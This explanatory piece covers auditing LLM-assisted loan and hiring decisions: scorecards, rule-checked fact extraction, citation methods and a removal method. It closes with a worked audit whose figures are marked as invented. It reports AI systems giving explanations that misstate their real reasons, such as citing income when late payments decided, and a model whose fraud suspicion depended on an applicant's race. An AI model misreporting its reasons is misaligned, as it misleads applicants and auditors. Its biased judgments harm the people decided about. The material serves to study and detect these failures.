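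Language models can help build scorecards. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes-or-no questions about loan applicants and answered them for each applicant. A logistic regression then gave each question a fixed weight. The largest weight, 0.652, was for whether an applicant's revolving debt, such as card balances, exceeded 40% of the limit. A "yes" multiplies the odds of a high-risk rating by e^0.652, or about 1.9, whatever the other answers are. Because the model simply adds the weights, explaining a score doesn't require dividing a joint effect between questions, but a lender must still choose which applicants to compare a refused one with.

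On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad risks, the scorecard was right 69.0% of the time. The same language model deciding directly was right only 50.7% of the time and rated 81% of applicants as bad risks. On another task, sorting news stories by topic, the readable scorecard was less accurate than the model, at 81.3% compared with 89.7%. Neither comparison shows how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up a complex statistical model, because the researchers didn't test one on the original columns of credit data.

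Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2025) also drop the weights in *Rule Forest*. Their scorecard gives one point for each "yes" and selects any case that reaches a threshold. They used it to predict which company founders would become highly successful and which of a sample of 5,000 small loans on the crowdfunding site Kiva would fail to attract enough lenders. It was as accurate as a version with learned weights, within the margin of error. Adding experts' own questions raised the share of selected founders who succeeded from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 6. But answering every question separately for the founders would take about 67 hours in sequence, compared with one or two hours for asking the model directly.

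The arithmetic in these scorecards is open to inspection, but a language model still answers the questions. Ordinary code could check whether a debt exceeds 40% of a limit. However, one founder question is whether the person has "a strong personal brand from media coverage", and a model's answer to that could easily depend on the founder's name. Griffin and colleagues also allowed only "yes" or "no", so missing information counted as "no". In a loan file, a "no" to "Any late payments?" might mean that the credit report never loaded. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend checking the accuracy of the answers separately from that of the final decisions.

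### A model reads the file and a rule decides

Many policies already state the rule, and the difficulty lies in reading the documents. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a design in which a language model only proposes facts. Adapted to Dana Reyes's file, it would work like this:

1. The model reads the payslip and returns a field, a value and a quotation, such as take-home pay, $2,900 and "Net pay: $2,900".
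2. Code checks that the quotation appears word for word in the payslip and that the value appears in the quotation.
3. A rule accepts the fact if a payslip is the kind of document that can establish it, and otherwise records why not.
4. A second rule compares the accepted figure with the $3,000 minimum and refuses the loan.
5. Code writes the reason from the rule that produced the refusal.

The late payments can't affect step 4, because the rule doesn't use them. A minimum the model learned in training can't affect it either, because the code sets the minimum. If the model finds no income figure, the value stays unknown instead of becoming zero.

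Handschuh and colleagues tested the design on 376 documents from 100 business agreements. A model working alone, with little time to reason, failed all six questions that required a complete list. With the model extracting facts and a set of rules compiling the lists, the system answered all ten test questions correctly. But the model alone was also right on single decisions and four-step chains, so for one loan the design may improve the explanation without improving accuracy. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, compared with 1.2 cents per question for the model alone, so it would pay for itself only after about 36 questions. With a small open model, the strict quotation check rejected correct values, and accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

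A wrong value can pass every check. For example, the $2,900 might be a real figure from the payslip that includes a one-off bonus. The model might also interpret an unclear deposit as wages for one applicant and as a gift for another, much as Claude Sonnet 4 suspected fraud in the janitor's application only when the application described him as Caucasian. The rule would then apply the policy correctly to a biased fact. A tester can look for this by changing the name and comparing the extracted facts. If the facts are identical, the name cannot have affected the decision, because the rule receives only those facts.

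The final wording can also misstate the decision. One safeguard that Handschuh and colleagues describe is to let a model phrase the result, then check that the text contains the decision word. They point out that a letter telling someone they are "not admitted" would pass a check for "admitted".

The design is much weaker if the model writes the rules again for each case. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models turn laws and case facts into small programs, which a computer then ran. On difficult US tax calculations, the best model got 44.4% right. The researchers examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3, all now superseded, failed on every attempt. Wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status, caused 42% to 52% of these failures, and wrong rules caused 31% to 35%. On housing law, wrong rules caused more than 90%. A program can therefore run without errors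 and show exactly how it reached its answer, even when it applied the wrong law.

A lender can reduce this risk by having experts approve one set of rules in advance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper by the developer of an eligibility engine, reports that the engine's results were completely consistent with the benchmark's formal rules. The paper attributes this consistency to the engine always executing its rules the same way, so the consistency is not evidence that the rules match the law.

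### Selecting the evidence before answering

Fixed rules don't suit questions that need judgement or a written answer. For these, a model can first select passages and then answer in a separate call that contains only those passages. The passages it left out cannot influence the second call. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls this attribution-first generation and notes that it is slow because it needs several model calls.

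Answering only from evidence selected beforehand can also lose information. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that drafts an answer, selects supporting evidence and combines the two. When the researchers dropped the draft and built answers only from the selected evidence, substantially fewer were correct. Selecting evidence is hardest when an answer depends on several documents. Buchmann and Gurevych found that GPT-5.2, citing as it wrote, named essentially every necessary document when one was enough, but only 87% of them when a correct answer required a chain of two to four. An evidence-first system that missed the same share would have to answer without those documents.

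The selecting model still sees the whole file, so Reyes's late payments could lead it to pick only the documents that make her look like a poor risk and leave out a letter about an upcoming raise. The second call would then refuse her because of her income. Its explanation would be accurate about that call, but the late payments would have determined what evidence it received. The answering model can also still use its memory.

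Most systems instead add citations while writing the answer or after finishing it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. Human raters judged that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations written during generation. They also found citations that were invented or pointed outside the collection in 37% of answers cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during generation. On a claim-checking task, citing during generation was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the relevant sources (27% against 74%).

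How the system picks the passage to cite may matter more than when it does so. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that having the model name its evidence gave better matches than searching for the most similar passage after writing the answer, because the most similar passage isn't always the best evidence. Both studies measured whether the cited passage supports the answer, not whether it influenced the answer. A citation written during generation might reflect that influence, but one that software finds afterwards cannot.

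### Removing what the explanation leaves out

The removal method that Luo and colleagues proposed in September 2026 keeps the model's explanation and changes the input to fit it. A second model lists the factors in the question, such as each candidate's age, gender and skills. The main model answers the question and explains its answer. The second model then deletes every factor that the explanation doesn't credit, and the main model answers the shortened question without seeing its first response. In the nurse example, the second model would delete gender before the main model answered again.

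If the second model identifies and deletes the factors correctly, they cannot influence the new answer. The new explanation is complete only if it credits the same factors as the first one. The researchers tested the method on questions with planted hints, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer, and on 100 questions designed to provoke social bias. The table shows the correlation between how much each factor affected the answers and how often the explanations credited it, where 1 is best.

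| Questions | Model | Ordinary prompt | Corrective instruction | Removal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Planted hints | Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Social bias | Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In the hint test, the corrective instruction told the model to ignore the user's opinion; in the bias test, it told the model to cite exactly the factors that influenced its answer. The improvement on the hint test is large, but a hint is a separate sentence that is easy to delete. On the bias questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap. The number of influential factors missing from explanations fell from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but rose from 15 to 16 for the smaller Qwen model.

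Luo and colleagues attribute that failure to inconsistency. Pairs of the smaller Qwen model's explanations for the same question disagreed about whether to credit a factor 11.4% of the time, compared with 6% to 8% for the other two models. The method therefore deleted different factors on each run, and new undisclosed influences replaced the old ones. Combining removal with splitting the question into parts and answering each separately cut the count from 15 to 6.

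The method doesn't address unsound explanations, which cite factors that had no effect. It also treats factors as independent, although deleting an applicant's gender achieves little if her first name stays. And it can make a decision worse while making its explanation complete. If late payments caused Reyes's refusal but the model wrote "insufficient income", the method would delete the late payments and rerun the model. If the model had been ignoring her income, it might now approve her, against the policy. The method would also delete a bankruptcy that the policy requires the model to count if the explanation didn't mention it.

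### A worked audit of the loan system

An audit can test any of these designs, or a system with none of them. In this invented example, an auditor draws 320 past decisions at random from the system that assessed Reyes and does the following:

1. Rebuild each original input from the log, and record which decisions the log doesn't allow anyone to rerun.
2. Run the files again without changing anything.
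3. Remove the passages the system cited. In a separate run, restore them and remove uncited passages of equal length.
4. For refusals that cite low income, raise the income above the minimum in every document that states it. As a control, raise it by $10, which leaves it below the minimum.
5. Change a fact that should not matter, such as the applicant's name.
6. Delete a document that the policy requires, and see whether a flag appears.

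The log allows exact reruns of 300 of the 320 decisions. That the other 20 can't be rerun exactly is itself an audit finding, and the rest of the analysis excludes them. Of the 300, 120 are refusals for "insufficient income". All the results below are invented, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Test | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 of 300 decisions changed (3%) | 2–6% |
| Cited passages removed | 36 of 300 changed (12%) | 9–16% |
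| Uncited passages removed | 33 of 300 changed (11%) | 8–15% |
| Income raised above the minimum | 78 of 120 refusals became approvals (65%) | 56–73% |
| Income raised by $10 | 5 of 120 became approvals (4%) | 2–9% |
| Name changed | 12 of 300 changed (4%) | 2–7% |
| Required document deleted | 0 of 300 produced no flag | up to 1% |

**The links.** An auditor who removed only the cited passages would see changes rise from 3% to 12% and might conclude that the links identify what mattered. But removing uncited text has almost the same effect. Suppose 20 files changed in both tests, 16 only when the cited text was missing and 13 only when the uncited text was. Then:

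difference = (16 − 13) ÷ 300 = 1 percentage point

standard error = √(16 + 13 − 3² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 ≈ 1.8 points

The 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to +4.5 points, so the links provide almost no information about which text influenced the decisions. The model may react to any missing text, or the uncited passages may contain evidence that it used but didn't cite. Replacing passages with irrelevant text of the same length would help distinguish these possibilities. The result also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the cited pages, because other documents may contain the same facts.

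Income made a difference in most of the 120 refusals, since the $10 control changed very few. For the 42 applications still refused at the higher income, the auditor restores the original income and deletes the late payments. If 18 become approvals, the late payments decided those cases and the stated reason, "insufficient income", was false. For the other 24, the auditor both raises the income and deletes the late payments. If 15 become approvals, either problem alone was enough for a refusal and the stated reason was incomplete. The remaining nine refusals depend on something else in the file.

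One run per version is enough to estimate a rate over many files, but not to classify a single refusal. Roy and colleagues evaluated each résumé 20 times, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. An auditor should similarly repeat the runs before telling any of these 18 applicants that their notice was wrong.

Changing names altered 12 decisions, hardly more than the 9 that changed by chance. If 8 of the 12 changes favoured one group and 4 favoured the other, the net effect is 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 3.6. In that case, the auditor couldn't rule out an effect of 3.4 points, the average among the undisclosed influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Detecting an effect that small takes well over 300 files, so the auditor should use more files for this test than for the others.

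**The flags.** A flag appeared every time the auditor deleted a required document. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this, the auditor solves for the rate p at which 300 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If 2,000 files a year arrive without a payslip, the system could still decide roughly 20 of them without a warning. The auditor should also count flags on complete files, because a system that flags every file would pass this test.

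### What outside auditors need

The displays and the log are not enough for this audit. An outside auditor needs:

- permission to submit altered files to the whole system that makes real decisions, including its search software, instructions and rules
- the exact stored inputs and outputs, with privacy protections
- a sample that the auditor draws from all decisions, so that the lender can't select convenient ones
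- the policy, to know which facts should matter and which documents are compulsory

The unchanged reruns also help confirm that the lender supplied the right system. If two new runs disagree with each other on 3% of files, but each disagrees with the stored decisions on 20%, the auditor is probably testing a different version from the one that made those decisions. None of the six steps requires access to the model's internals, though finding out whether a fact came from a document or from memory may require it.

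### What the audit cannot establish

The audit tests only the influences that someone thought to change. Software can suggest more candidates, as in the search by Arcuschin and colleagues. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model compares items in pairs and describes how they differ. This method recovered more of the known features in artificial cover letters than asking a model to list features directly. The descriptions can also help show what a model rewards. A feature that no comparison reveals would still go untested.

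The results also describe the system's behaviour rather than the model's internal computation. If two internal processes gave the same decisions on every file the auditor tried, the auditor could not tell them apart, although they might treat the next unusual applicant differently.

Roy and colleagues warn that changing the model, its instructions, its output format or the screening rules can alter the behaviour an earlier audit measured. The lender should therefore rerun the audit after each change. Reusing the same 300 files makes the comparison more precise, but developers may adjust the system until those files pass, so the auditor should add new ones each time.
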